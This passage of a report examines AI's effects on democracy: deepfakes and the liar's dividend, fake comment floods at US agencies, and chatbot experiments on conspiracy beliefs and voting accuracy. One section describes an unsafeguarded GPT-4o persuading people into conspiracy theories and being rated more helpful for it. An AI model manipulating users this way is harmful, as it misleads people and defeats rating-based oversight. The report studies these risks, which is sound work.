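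The evidence is less clear that the liars gained because fakes exist. In one experiment, politicians who claimed a story was misinformation did only 0.06 standard deviations better than those who simply denied it, a difference that could be due to chance. A politician might have gained almost as much from an ordinary lie decades ago. The false claims also didn't lower people's trust in the media compared with when the politician said nothing, although each participant saw only one or two of these claims.

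Video may offer less protection now that deepfakes are better and more familiar. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports an experiment from early 2024 in which 182 people, mostly German students, saw genuine footage of an American state politician slurring a speech, along with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants who then read a claim that the video was a deepfake rated the politician's leadership 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read an apology.

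That is a large effect, but apologizing means admitting that the video is real, so the comparison combines the gain from lying with the loss from confessing. Grohmann and colleagues estimate that only about 0.2 of the 1.2 points came from people thinking that the video was manipulated. A comparison with silence, as in the earlier experiments, would probably have shown a smaller dividend.

Outside experiments, such denials can fail badly. In 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said that a leaked recording of him was AI-generated, but investigations found it authentic. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, classified 105 of the most-liked comments on his statement and found that 91% distrusted it and 2% believed it. People who comment on a politician's posts don't represent the public, and many of these commenters already disliked him. Others argued that the recording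 had too many inside jokes, local expressions and overlapping voices for AI to have made it. That argument was sensible in 2023 but gets weaker as AI improves.

A denial can also be useful without convincing anyone. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers war-crimes trials, where a commander might say that a recording of him giving an unlawful order was made by cloning his voice. Even if the judges reject the claim, prosecutors may have to spend time and money proving the recording is genuine.

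### Wars and emergencies

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 showed how hard it can be to prove that a video is real. After a televised address by Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, social media users claimed that he had six fingers and must be an AI double used to cover up his death. *Netanyahu denies death rumours in social media clip* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) explains that low-quality copies of the video had distorted the light on his hand. Netanyahu then filmed himself in a café, holding up five fingers, and the café posted its own pictures of the visit. An Iranian news agency declared the new video fake, and Grok also called it fake in some replies.

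*What's real anymore?* (Chopra, 2026) reports that one detection tool rated the café video 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, while others classified it as real. One post about the six fingers had nearly five million views. That count shows that the rumour spread widely, but not how many people believed it or changed their behaviour because of it.

Chopra also reports that the news agency AFP published more than 500 corrections of false information about the war in the conflict's first month or so. Between a fifth and a quarter involved AI, so most of the falsehoods were made without it. Some fakes depicted real events. After a deadly strike on a primary school in Minab, an official Iranian account posted a picture of a child's bloodstained backpack that was very likely AI-generated. "Likely AI edited, but the meaning is real," one Reddit user wrote. But a fake picture of a real atrocity helps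 anyone who wants to deny the atrocity, because they can truthfully say the picture is fake.

In an emergency, even a few hours of doubt can do harm. In December 2025, after a small earthquake in north-west England, a picture that was probably AI-generated seemed to show a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. The BBC reported that the rail operator stopped trains for about an hour and a half while it inspected the bridge, delaying 32 services. The operator was right to check, but repeated hoaxes would cause more disruption, and an operator that learned to ignore them might also ignore a real collapse.

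People are not good at telling AI-generated media from real media. Alexander Diel and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 56 papers and found that people judged correctly about 56% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing. In an online Microsoft quiz, about 12,500 people were right about 62% of the time.

Poor picture quality can make people suspicious. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), 22 of 162 viewers thought a clear synthetic video had been altered, while 59 were unsure. When the video was less clear, 126 of 171 noticed an alteration. People may spot crude fakes this way, but they could also reject genuine footage that, like Netanyahu's address, has lost quality through copying.

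### What fakes and warnings do to belief

Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020) ran an early experiment on whether deepfakes deceive people or only confuse them. They showed 2,005 British adults a deepfake in which Barack Obama seems to insult Donald Trump. Some saw a clip of 4 or 26 seconds, and others saw the full video, which reveals that the comedian Jordan Peele provides the voice. About 16% of those who saw a short clip, and 17% of those who saw the full video, believed that Obama had said it. But 36% of those who saw a short clip were unsure, compared with 27.5% of those who saw the full video.

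Uncertain people also reported less trust in news on social media. Vaccari and Chadwick conclude that deepfakes can reduce trust by creating uncertainty. But judging from their figures, the short clips lowered trust overall by only about 0.01 points on a four-point scale. The link between uncertainty and lower trust is also a correlation, so something else about the uncertain people may explain it.

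PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes American and Dutch experiments in which deepfakes hurt politicians' reputations even among viewers who didn't believe them, though most of the harm faded within a week. But the harm may have little to do with AI. In a 2020 experiment with 5,724 Americans, deepfakes deceived people no more than other fake news did, and hurt their targets about as much as traditional attack ads did, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*.

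Warnings about deepfakes can make people doubt genuine videos. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, showed 1,396 Americans a video of an actor posing as a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before using conventional medicine. Half saw the genuine video and half saw a deepfake version. Half of each group also saw a warning above the video that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said. On a seven-point scale, the warning increased the belief that the video was fake by 0.5 points among people who saw the deepfake and by 0.73 points among those who saw the genuine video.

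In a second experiment, 1,925 people who knew that Mitt Romney was a Republican watched a genuine clip from 2002 in which he promised to protect abortion rights. The warning raised the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24% to 35%. It also lowered by 14 percentage points the share who correctly said that Romney had once supported access to abortion.

These effects may be larger than those of a typical news report, because a warning directly above a video can make people suspect that video. Practical training may work better than general warnings. In a newer study, written information and interactive games both made people better at spotting political deepfakes, one of the researchers writes in The Conway Daily Sun. Such training is an improvement only if people don't also start rejecting genuine videos.

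### Blanket distrust and useful scepticism

Imagine a listener who hears ten true claims and ten false ones, and believes eight of the true claims and four of the false ones. The listener judged 14 of the 20 correctly. Suppose a warning then makes the listener believe three fewer claims of each kind. Now suppose the listener instead learns to check sources, and believes three fewer false claims but still believes eight true ones.

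| | True claims believed (of 10) | False claims believed (of 10) | Correct judgments (of 20) | Correct judgments of 100 claims, if 90 are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8 | 4 | 14 | 78 |
| Belief falls equally in all claims | 5 | 1 | 14 | 54 |
| Belief falls only in false claims | 8 | 1 | 17 | 81 |

Blanket distrust doesn't make the listener any better at telling truth from falsehood. The number of correct judgments stays at 14, because for each false claim the listener stops believing, they also stop believing a true one. The last column applies the same rates of belief to a mostly true news diet, where blanket distrust does much more harm. If 90 of the 100 claims were false, as they might be in a bad wartime feed, blanket distrust would instead raise the number of correct judgments from 62 to 86. Some loss of trust is therefore a reasonable response to large numbers of fakes, provided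 that people don't extend it to sources that are still reliable.

A test that shows people only fakes can't distinguish doubt about fakes from blanket distrust, because both would look like an improvement. The photographic test in *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) avoids this problem by having each participant judge ten real and ten synthetic images. The warnings that Ternovski and colleagues tested reduced belief in genuine videos at least as much as in the deepfake, which counts as blanket distrust.

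### Surveys of trust

*A Crisis of Political Trust?* (Viktor Valgarðsson and colleagues, 2025) combines more than 3,000 surveys conducted in 143 countries between 1958 and 2019, the longest international record of political trust. In democracies, trust in parliament fell by about nine percentage points between 1990 and 2019, and trust in government also tended to decline. But trust in the police rose by about 13 points. People evidently became more critical of politicians without losing faith in every institution that carries out their decisions.

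Chatbots and modern deepfakes can't have caused that decline, because the record ends three years before ChatGPT's release. But low trust may make their effects worse, since a citizen who already distrusts the government has less reason to believe it when it says a recording is fake.

A survey trend alone can't show what caused a change, because too many things change at once. The share of Americans who trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time fell from 77% in 1964 to 36% in 1974. Those years included the Vietnam War, the Watergate scandal and high inflation, and television became the main source of news. Any of these could have lowered trust, and researchers can't observe the same country without television. A fall in trust since 2022 would be just as hard to attribute to chatbots, because they spread at the same time as wars and higher prices.

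Mobile internet reached different regions at different times, which helped researchers separate its effect on confidence in government from other causes. ChatGPT became available in most countries at once, so its effect is harder to isolate this way. Distrust may also make people more likely to call a video fake. In the German experiment, people who thought the genuine video was manipulated tended to trust the media less, but that correlation doesn't establish whether the belief or the distrust came first.

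Surveys are better at showing what people fear. In an eight-country survey cited in Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic (Yet)*, 84% of people were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content. Before the 2024 American election, 57% of adults told the Pew Research Center they were extremely or very concerned about people using AI to spread misleading information about the candidates. Reviewers found far fewer fakes that year than forecasts had suggested.

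People also worry much more about others than about themselves. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Disconcerted Public* (2024) found that 70% of respondents in Germany saw at least a moderately high risk that disinformation would influence other people's opinions, but only 16% considered themselves vulnerable. Many respondents are probably underestimating their own vulnerability, overestimating other people's, or both. Those who overestimate other people's vulnerability may conclude that deceived voters decided an election, even if manipulation hardly affected it.

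### Can alarm itself do damage?

Some researchers think that warnings about disinformation cause part of the harm they describe. *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2024) reports a May 2022 experiment in which 1,790 Americans were assigned to read an alarmist article about online disinformation, a balanced one, or nothing. The balanced article described the same research as the alarmist one but added studies showing that disinformation had limited reach and influence.

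People who read the alarmist article were less satisfied with American democracy, by 0.19 points on a seven-point scale, or about 0.11 standard deviations. They were also slightly more willing to restrict speech online. Both results only narrowly reached statistical significance, and other experiments have found mixed evidence that alarmist messages lower satisfaction. The article did not measurably reduce support for democracy as a system or willingness to accept election results. That willingness was modest to begin with. Asked whether it is important to accept a result even if the winners repeatedly used false information, participants averaged only 4.3 out of 7.

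The balanced article makes the result harder to interpret. It lowered people's sense of threat by 0.81 points, almost five times as much as the alarmist article raised it, but satisfaction with democracy didn't change. If fear of disinformation made people dissatisfied, reducing it that much should have made them more satisfied. Perhaps dissatisfaction is easier to create than to remove, or the alarmist article affected people in some other way. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expect repeated warnings to have a larger effect than one article, which is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it.

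Defenders of warnings can reply that a warning may be accurate, and that if people become less satisfied with democracy because they have learned about a real problem, the problem is to blame. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch do not apply their argument to countries that are at war, have weak media or are under sustained foreign influence, because disinformation is probably more dangerous there. Their balanced article relied on studies from before chatbots were widely used, so an equally reassuring article today would need newer evidence.

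But accuracy isn't enough to make a warning helpful. The alarmist article contained no false statements but misled readers by leaving out the evidence on the other side, much as a chatbot can slant an answer using only true facts. Specific warnings are also more helpful than general ones. When officials told New Hampshire voters that the calls imitating Joe Biden were fake, people could reject those calls and go on trusting genuine ones. A message that any recording might be fake gives people no way to tell which ones to reject.

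Fact-checkers' records could help make warnings more proportionate. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, assessed 112 pieces of false information that the British charity Full Fact had investigated for possible use of AI. They judged that 46 could contribute to serious harm, such as riots, fraud or damage to people's health, and that the other 66 had little or no potential for harm, in 24 cases because too few people believed them. The fact-checkers were certain in only 33 cases that AI was involved. But if officials raised the alarm about all 112, they would draw much of the public's attention to false information that was unlikely to hurt anyone.

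## Flooded public institutions: comments, complaints and letters to lawmakers

A flood of false or machine-written messages can make governing harder without changing any citizen's mind. Officials may misjudge what the public wants, or have so much to read that they miss important messages.

### How American agencies consult the public

Congress leaves much of the detail of American law to agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency making a rule usually has to publish a draft, accept comments from anyone, often for 30 to 60 days, and consider them. It then publishes the final rule with an explanation that responds to the significant points. If the agency ignores an important objection, a court can strike the rule down.

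Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, point out that the act does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Suppose an agency proposes that factories fit a new filter. One engineer who shows that the filter doesn't fit older chimneys may force a change, whereas 100,000 identical letters against filters add little to the legal case. The agency can check the engineer's measurements, so it doesn't matter who the engineer is or whether a chatbot helped write the letter. But if a resident writes that a factory's fumes make her children ill, the value of her letter depends on whether she exists and is telling the truth.

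The number of comments still matters politically because reporters quote it and elected officials notice it. A large volume of letters also takes time to read and may bury a useful one, such as an engineer's. Marcum and Paine, who used to handle comments for the federal government, found that agencies published an average of about 46,000 comments a year from 2000 to 2007 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. A small number of controversial rules drew most of these comments, and the rise began long before chatbots.

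### The net-neutrality comments of 2017

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net-neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. It received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced about 8.5 million in favour of repeal, using real people's names without their consent. A 19-year-old student who opposed repeal had used a program to submit 7.7 million comments under invented names.

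More than 90% of the bot-written comments in favour of repeal were not unique, which helped investigators spot them. A language model could have worded each comment differently.

The FCC's chairman had announced his plan to repeal the rules before the comment period opened, and the commission repealed them that December. The false comments therefore probably didn't change the decision, but they made the comments as a whole almost useless as a guide to public opinion.

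### AI-written letters to state legislators

In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether lawmakers could recognise letters written by AI. They wrote letters on six political issues and used them to train GPT-3, an early language model, to write hundreds more from left-wing and right-wing positions. They then sent about 35,000 emails to some 7,200 state legislators, randomly choosing who received human-written letters and who received AI-written ones. On three issues, the reply rates for the two kinds were statistically indistinguishable. On the other three, the AI letters got fewer replies, but the difference averaged only 2%.

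Current models are much stronger than GPT-3 and would probably do at least as well. But a reply is a limited measure of influence. Some offices answer every letter with a standard text, so they would treat AI and human letters alike even if staff recognised every AI letter. The experiment also didn't measure whether anyone's vote changed. When Kreps and Kriner revealed the experiment, some legislators said they could spot AI letters because they knew how their constituents wrote. A newer model that can imitate local speech would make that harder.

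### Suspicious comments since 2025

In the best-documented recent cases, nobody has shown that AI wrote the suspicious comments.

| Case | Did AI write the comments? | Were the senders real? | Did a decision change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal rule on retirement accounts, 2026 | Not shown | In five cases, the named person or a relative denied it | No evidence of it |
| Inflated comment counts, up to September 2026 | AI wasn't needed | The extra numbers represented nobody | No evidence of it |
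| Gas heaters in the Los Angeles area, 2025 | Suspected, but the firm denies it | Two confirmed and three denied it | The board rejected the rules, for disputed reasons |
| Gas water heaters in the San Francisco Bay Area, 2025–26 | Suspected, because the firm advertises AI | Ten people denied it | Staff proposed a delay, but the district later adopted the rules with changes |

Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026) describes a Bloomberg investigation of comments on a Trump administration proposal for 401(k) plans, the workplace accounts in which many Americans save for retirement. Nearly 12,000 supportive comments used only five templates, and some carried the names of dead people. More than 30,000 comments opposed the proposal, so most commenters were against it even with the false comments counted. The administration also needed no persuading to support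 its own plan. The repeated wording suggests that the comments were not written with generative AI, since a chatbot could easily have varied it.

An even simpler trick worked on regulations.gov, which collects comments for most federal agencies. Anyone who attached a file could claim to represent up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to the public comment count. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe testing this on a Bureau of Land Management proposal, whose count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. On a separate proposal about federal grants, reporters cited 500,000 comments as a sign of public interest, but the site had posted fewer than 165,000.

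The government removed the question on 4 September 2026. Marcum and Haddad then checked a random sample of 300 proposed rules and found that most counts of comments received were close to the number posted. But a maintenance order for one aircraft model showed 656,575 comments received and four posted. They couldn't prove that someone had inflated this count, but they couldn't think of another explanation.

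### Two fights over gas heaters

The most likely case of false comments helping to defeat a rule comes from southern California. The South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people, spent nearly two years on rules that would have put a fee on gas furnaces and water heaters and set rising sales targets for electric ones. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. On 6 June 2025 its board rejected them by seven votes to five, after receiving more than 20,000 comments against them, when most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments.

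GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprinted Los Angeles Times investigation, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that sells "AI-powered" advocacy software. Matt Klink, a consultant, had hired the company. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the owner of the region's gas utility. He didn't say who had paid for the campaign.

Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive later denied using AI in this campaign. According to Planning Magazine, the district's staff became suspicious after examining the emails' language and metadata, but did not conclude that AI had written them. Weinberg (2026) is less careful in *California Sees Ways AI Can Support Policymaking*, describing all 20,000 emails as AI-generated.

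It is also unclear how many senders were real. CiviClick says it contacted more than half a million people, so 20,000 of them could have agreed to send a message. Staff wrote to 172 supposed senders and got five replies, three of them from people who knew nothing about the emails. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share of false comments could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't random, because someone who discovers a forged letter in their name has more reason to reply. At least some of the emails were clearly careless, including one that thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule his own agency had written.

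People inside the district told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. The board voted seven to five, so changing two members' minds would have been enough to decide the outcome. Klink said the emails had made "a massive difference", but consultants have a reason to exaggerate their success.

The board had other reasons to vote no, including real opposition that the emails may have made look larger than it was. The US attorney in Los Angeles had threatened legal action, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SoCal air regulators vote to relax rules* (2025), and Klink said that almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. About 250 people joined the meeting in person or online. Legal Planet's *Why Did SoCal Air Regulators Reject Clean Air Rules?* (2025), written months before the newspaper investigation, describes a long run of opponents complaining about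 gas bans and costs. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* reports that the board also agreed to consider less strict options, citing costs and the strain on the electricity grid.

A similar campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area was less successful. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that at least 85 letters against phasing out gas water heaters came from a software company that uses AI. The Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid the company. Chevron gave the council about $150,000 during the same campaign, though the council wouldn't say what the money was for. In spring 2026, the air district's staff recommended delaying the phase-out rules by a year. The district has since adopted the rules with major changes, and they take effect in 2028, according to Canary Media's *Bay Area finalizes rules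 to boost heat-pump water heater adoption*.

### Complaints about credit records

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) forwards people's complaints to banks and other financial companies and expects a reply. According to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), the bureau received about 352,400 complaints in 2019, 1.7 million in 2023 and 6.6 million in 2025. Of the 2025 complaints, 88% concerned credit reporting, which supplies the records lenders use to judge whether someone will repay a loan.

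AI can't explain the whole increase, because complaints nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The bureau largely blames credit repair firms, which charge people to get bad entries, some of them accurate, removed from their credit records. Frank on Fraud's *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database* analysed 3.8 million published complaints and found that 43% contained text copied from templates. Another likely cause is a scam that spread on TikTok in 2025, according to American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff*.

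*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimated that by August 2024 AI had helped to write about 18% of the text in complaints. The method estimates the share of AI text across a large collection by comparing how often certain words appear in human and AI writing. It can't show which complaints are false, or how many people would have complained without AI.

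Nobody knows how many of the senders were genuine, either. Companies confirmed a business relationship with the person named in about 90% of the complaints they received from the bureau, but a credit repair firm may have sent the complaint without that person's permission. Companies also returned about 470,000 complaints as suspected fraud. One credit bureau made more than 90% of those returns, so the figure may reflect that company's policy as much as fraud.

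The CFPB still forwarded 97% of these complaints within a day, and companies answered more than 99% on time. But the bureau says the volume has made complaints a less reliable guide to market problems, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System* (2026).

WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB?* (2026) reports that the bureau has also called the system "overwhelmed by fictitious claims" while proposing to cut the team that handles complaints by 40% from its size at the start of 2025. As with Offe's hurricane, the damage depends on the institution's capacity to handle complaints as well as on how many arrive.

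### When the senders are real

A message is deceptive if the named sender never approved it, or if one person poses as many. Whether AI wrote it is a poor test of manipulation. Form letters are a normal part of politics, and they don't mislead officials about public support if the people who signed them agreed to do so. Someone who gives a chatbot a few notes and checks the letter it writes is also taking part in politics, perhaps for the first time.

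AI writing tools can help people who lack money or education. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* found that AI-assisted complaints were slightly more common in areas with fewer college graduates. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) cites experiments and observational research by Sang and Bae which suggest that AI assistance improves a complaint's chance of success. If so, some of the new complaints come from people who had a good case but couldn't explain it well.

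Genuine participation can still overload a government. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 surges in demand, in 11 jurisdictions, that officials or other credible sources blamed on AI. Caseloads at some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, rose by 55% in 2025, and the courts largely attributed the rise to AI-generated claims. In almost all 84 cases, people used AI to write the text and handled the rest of the process themselves.

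Schmitz and colleagues included only surges that someone had already blamed on AI, so their collection can't show how much AI contributed. AI can be a convenient explanation for an understaffed office, and only some of the surges began around ChatGPT's release. Still, officials themselves blamed AI in 58 cases, across services as different as courts, benefits and planning, so they probably weren't all mistaken.

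More participation can also shift power between groups of real citizens. A British service called Objector uses AI to search planning applications for grounds to object, then writes the letters. Its users may have valid points, but people who would live in the new homes often don't know it yet, so they can't write in support. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) makes a related argument about laws that citizens propose and put to a vote. The cost of hiring lawyers and collecting signatures used to limit such proposals to well-organised groups. AI could open the process to more people, but voters might then face more proposals than they have time to consider. Altman's worst case, in which AI pushes through a mass deportation law, is an invented scenario.

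### Defences and what they cost

Schmitz and colleagues expect governments to be able to stop most floods of submissions. Fees and limits on the number of submissions are quick to introduce, but a fee that deters a spammer may also deter a poor person with a strong claim, and a limit on numbers doesn't stop submissions from getting longer. Hiring more staff avoids both problems but is slow and expensive.

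**Identity checks** can stop people from using invented or stolen names. An agency could require each sender to confirm by email before it accepts a comment, which should work better than contacting people afterwards, an approach that drew five replies from 172 people. But California law lets people comment at local meetings under an alias, and someone criticising an employer or the police may have good reason to. Financial companies have suggested that the CFPB restrict repeated complaints from the same internet address. JD Supra's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal* reports a consumer group's objection that this could shut out people who use library computers.

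The CFPB has already made complaining harder. Since February 2026, it has warned people to dispute errors with the credit bureaus first and required them to confirm that they are eligible to complain. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFPB Takes Steps to Reduce the Number of People Who Seek Help* (2026) calls some of the required statements legally dubious. The CFPB developed its later reforms with the credit bureaus, among other companies, according to Goodwin's *The Bureau Moves to Clean Up a Complaint System* (2026). The credit bureaus know the system's problems well, but they also benefit if they face fewer complaints.

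**De-duplication** means grouping identical messages so that staff read the text once. The EPA often posts one letter to represent thousands. On a recent water rule, it had received 121,798 comments and posted 2,095, including 47 that represented mass campaigns. This saves a lot of work at little legal risk, because repeating an argument doesn't make it stronger. But it hides how many people cared enough to write, and it works less well if AI words each letter differently. Software can group letters by meaning instead, but it might discard one that contains a new fact.

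Looking for AI text is less useful. A perfect detector would have flagged nearly a fifth of the text in CFPB complaints in 2024, much of it probably from real people with real problems. A California law signed on 30 September 2026 instead targets deception, banning anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). People may still use AI for their own messages if they don't send many more than a person normally would. But if CiviClick did not use AI, as it claims, the ban would not have covered its emails.

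The law also lets agencies use detection tools, but the tools it refers to are designed for images, video and sound, not text. *SB 1159* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, includes a warning from a free-speech group that an agency could declare a real person to be an AI and ignore their request. Officials would then benefit from a form of the liar's dividend, the ability to dismiss something real by claiming it is fake.

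**AI triage**, in which software sorts and summarises messages, can help staff cope with genuine participation. Weinberg reports that it helped Fort Collins, Colorado, analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land. But an accurate summary of 20,000 forged letters would still mislead officials. A summary may also leave out an unusual objection that a court would expect the agency to answer. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports concerns that agencies using AI will find their decisions harder to explain and defend. Staff can reduce that risk by linking each point in a summary to the original comments, though somebody still has to check the links. California linked its summaries this way when it asked public employees how to make government more efficient.

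**Random panels** avoid the flood because officials choose at random whom to ask. A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen adults can estimate support for a rule to within about three percentage points, and 20,000 extra emails won't change the result. On a complicated subject, a panel of perhaps 100 people can spend several days questioning experts before giving its opinion. Panels take months to organise, and most people decline the invitation, so those who accept may not be typical of the public. Panels also can't replace open comments, because 100 randomly chosen people are unlikely to include the engineer who knows that a required filter won't fit.

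## Experiments in which AI improves knowledge and agreement

A chatbot that can argue for one side of a referendum can also correct a false belief, explain how to register to vote or draft a compromise. Researchers have tested all three uses, often with the same models and methods they use to study persuasion.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a hard test, because many psychologists thought people believed them for emotional or social reasons and would ignore contrary evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 believers discuss their theories with GPT-4 Turbo. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. In Hackenburg's study, by contrast, GPT-4o's effect on political opinions shrank by more than half within a month.

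To find out why the dialogues work, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed one ingredient at a time. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. An AI condensed this into one statement, which they rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The AI then argued against the theory, and participants rated the statement again. The first experiment, with 1,290 people, included these versions:

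| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants told that the conversation was a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the ban on evidence and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. The experiment was too small to reliably detect differences of less than six or seven points, so tone or length could still matter somewhat. In a second experiment, with a newer model, belief fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 among people who chatted about something unrelated. A single message tailored to the participant's reasons lowered belief by 11.8 points, so most of the effect didn't require a conversation. Costello and colleagues suggest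 that humans might do about as well if they could supply the same evidence, but hardly anyone knows enough about every theory a believer might name.

These results support Mercier's view that people accept surprising claims when given good arguments for them. They fit less well with his view that people often hold false beliefs to justify what they already wanted to think, because new facts shouldn't change such beliefs much.

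However, most participants remained believers. In the second experiment, the average rating after the standard conversation was still 65.9, and only 23% of those who had leaned towards belief ended up leaning against it. Wardle (2026) observes that research on countering false beliefs with language models has mostly measured short-term changes in attitude. Someone who becomes less sure that an election was stolen may still refuse to accept the result.

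The participants had also signed up for a paid survey, and a committed believer might never start such a conversation at home. Distrust of AI may be less of an obstacle, since even people with fairly low trust in it changed their ratings by about 11 points more than a control group did. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes another experiment, in which belief fell by about 12 points whether the researchers called the source an AI or a human expert.

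### The same method in reverse

An AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, participants discussed a theory they were unsure about with a version of GPT-4o that had no safeguards. Belief in the theory fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against it and rose by 13.7 points when the AI argued for it.

Participants rated the AI that promoted conspiracy theories higher for the strength of its arguments, the new information it provided and its cooperative attitude. A company that relied on customers' ratings to detect manipulation would therefore miss it and might reward it.

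The truth did have an advantage when the researchers told the AI to use only factual arguments. This instruction cut the AI's ability to promote conspiracy theories by 67% but left its ability to debunk them intact. Some of the harmful effect remained because the AI could still mislead people by choosing and arranging true facts. A manipulator would have no reason to give that instruction, so the advantage depends on who controls the chatbot.

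A corrective conversation immediately afterwards left people believing the theory 5.8 points less than they had at the start. That is encouraging for researchers, who can make sure every participant gets the correction, but outside an experiment most people who had been misled would not know they needed one.

### Chatbots against internet search

Most people who ask a chatbot about politics want information. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 people in Britain and found that 13% of eligible voters had used AI for political information relevant to their choice in the 2024 general election. In randomised trials, 2,858 people then researched political issues either with a chatbot or by searching the internet themselves. Both groups came to believe more true claims and fewer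 false ones, by about the same amount.

This is good evidence against the fear that replacing search engines with chatbots will misinform people. But people also learned no more from the chatbots than from search engines, which they already had. Chatbots would make the public better informed only if they attracted people who would otherwise not have looked anything up, or saved people enough time to look up more.

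### How accurate are answers about voting?

Voters need to know their state's current rules, which a chatbot trained on older text can easily get wrong. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) collected 2,400 answers from six chatbots in June for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, an audit published by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies disinformation and extremism. They asked about ten American states, in English and Spanish. For each state, 15 of the 20 questions covered practical matters such as registration and postal voting, and the other five contained false or misleading claims about elections.

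On the practical questions, 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones. Many of the others were correct but left out something important, such as a deadline. Outdated or wrong answers made up 12% of the English answers and 18% of the Spanish ones. Two answers from Meta's Muse Spark gave the wrong date for Election Day.

The best model, GPT-5.5, gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time in English and 82% in Spanish. Muse Spark did so 61% and 38% of the time, but the researchers had to test it by hand, so its results aren't directly comparable. They asked each question only once. They also chose states with recent legal changes or disputes, where chatbots were more likely to fail, so the figures probably understate accuracy for the country as a whole.

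Another audit had much more favourable results. Bode and Groome report that Kevin Greene of Princeton found that chatbot answers about voter eligibility and the time, place and manner of voting were accurate about 92 to 95% of the time. Much of the difference may come from how strictly each audit treated omissions. If incomplete answers count as accurate, the first audit's English score rises from 71% to 88%. Greene also found that the chatbots were less accurate in Spanish than in English or Chinese.

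Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* describes an earlier test that also found more errors in Spanish, with inaccurate information in 52% of Spanish answers and 43% of English ones. In Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, reviewers rated about half of 130 English answers inaccurate. These tests used different questions and standards, so we can't use them to measure progress precisely, but the newer models seem much better. But if Spanish speakers still get more wrong answers, more of them could miss a deadline or arrive without the right documents, and they would have good reason to think the election was unfair to them.

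Questions about candidates and political news are harder for chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI tested four chatbots and found a factual error in nearly 36% of their answers about elections. CyberScoop describes tests in which ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates in primaries for governor 88.9% of the time. Fewer than 40% of the answers included a link to a state's election website, where voters could check them.

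### Old conspiracy theories and new fakes

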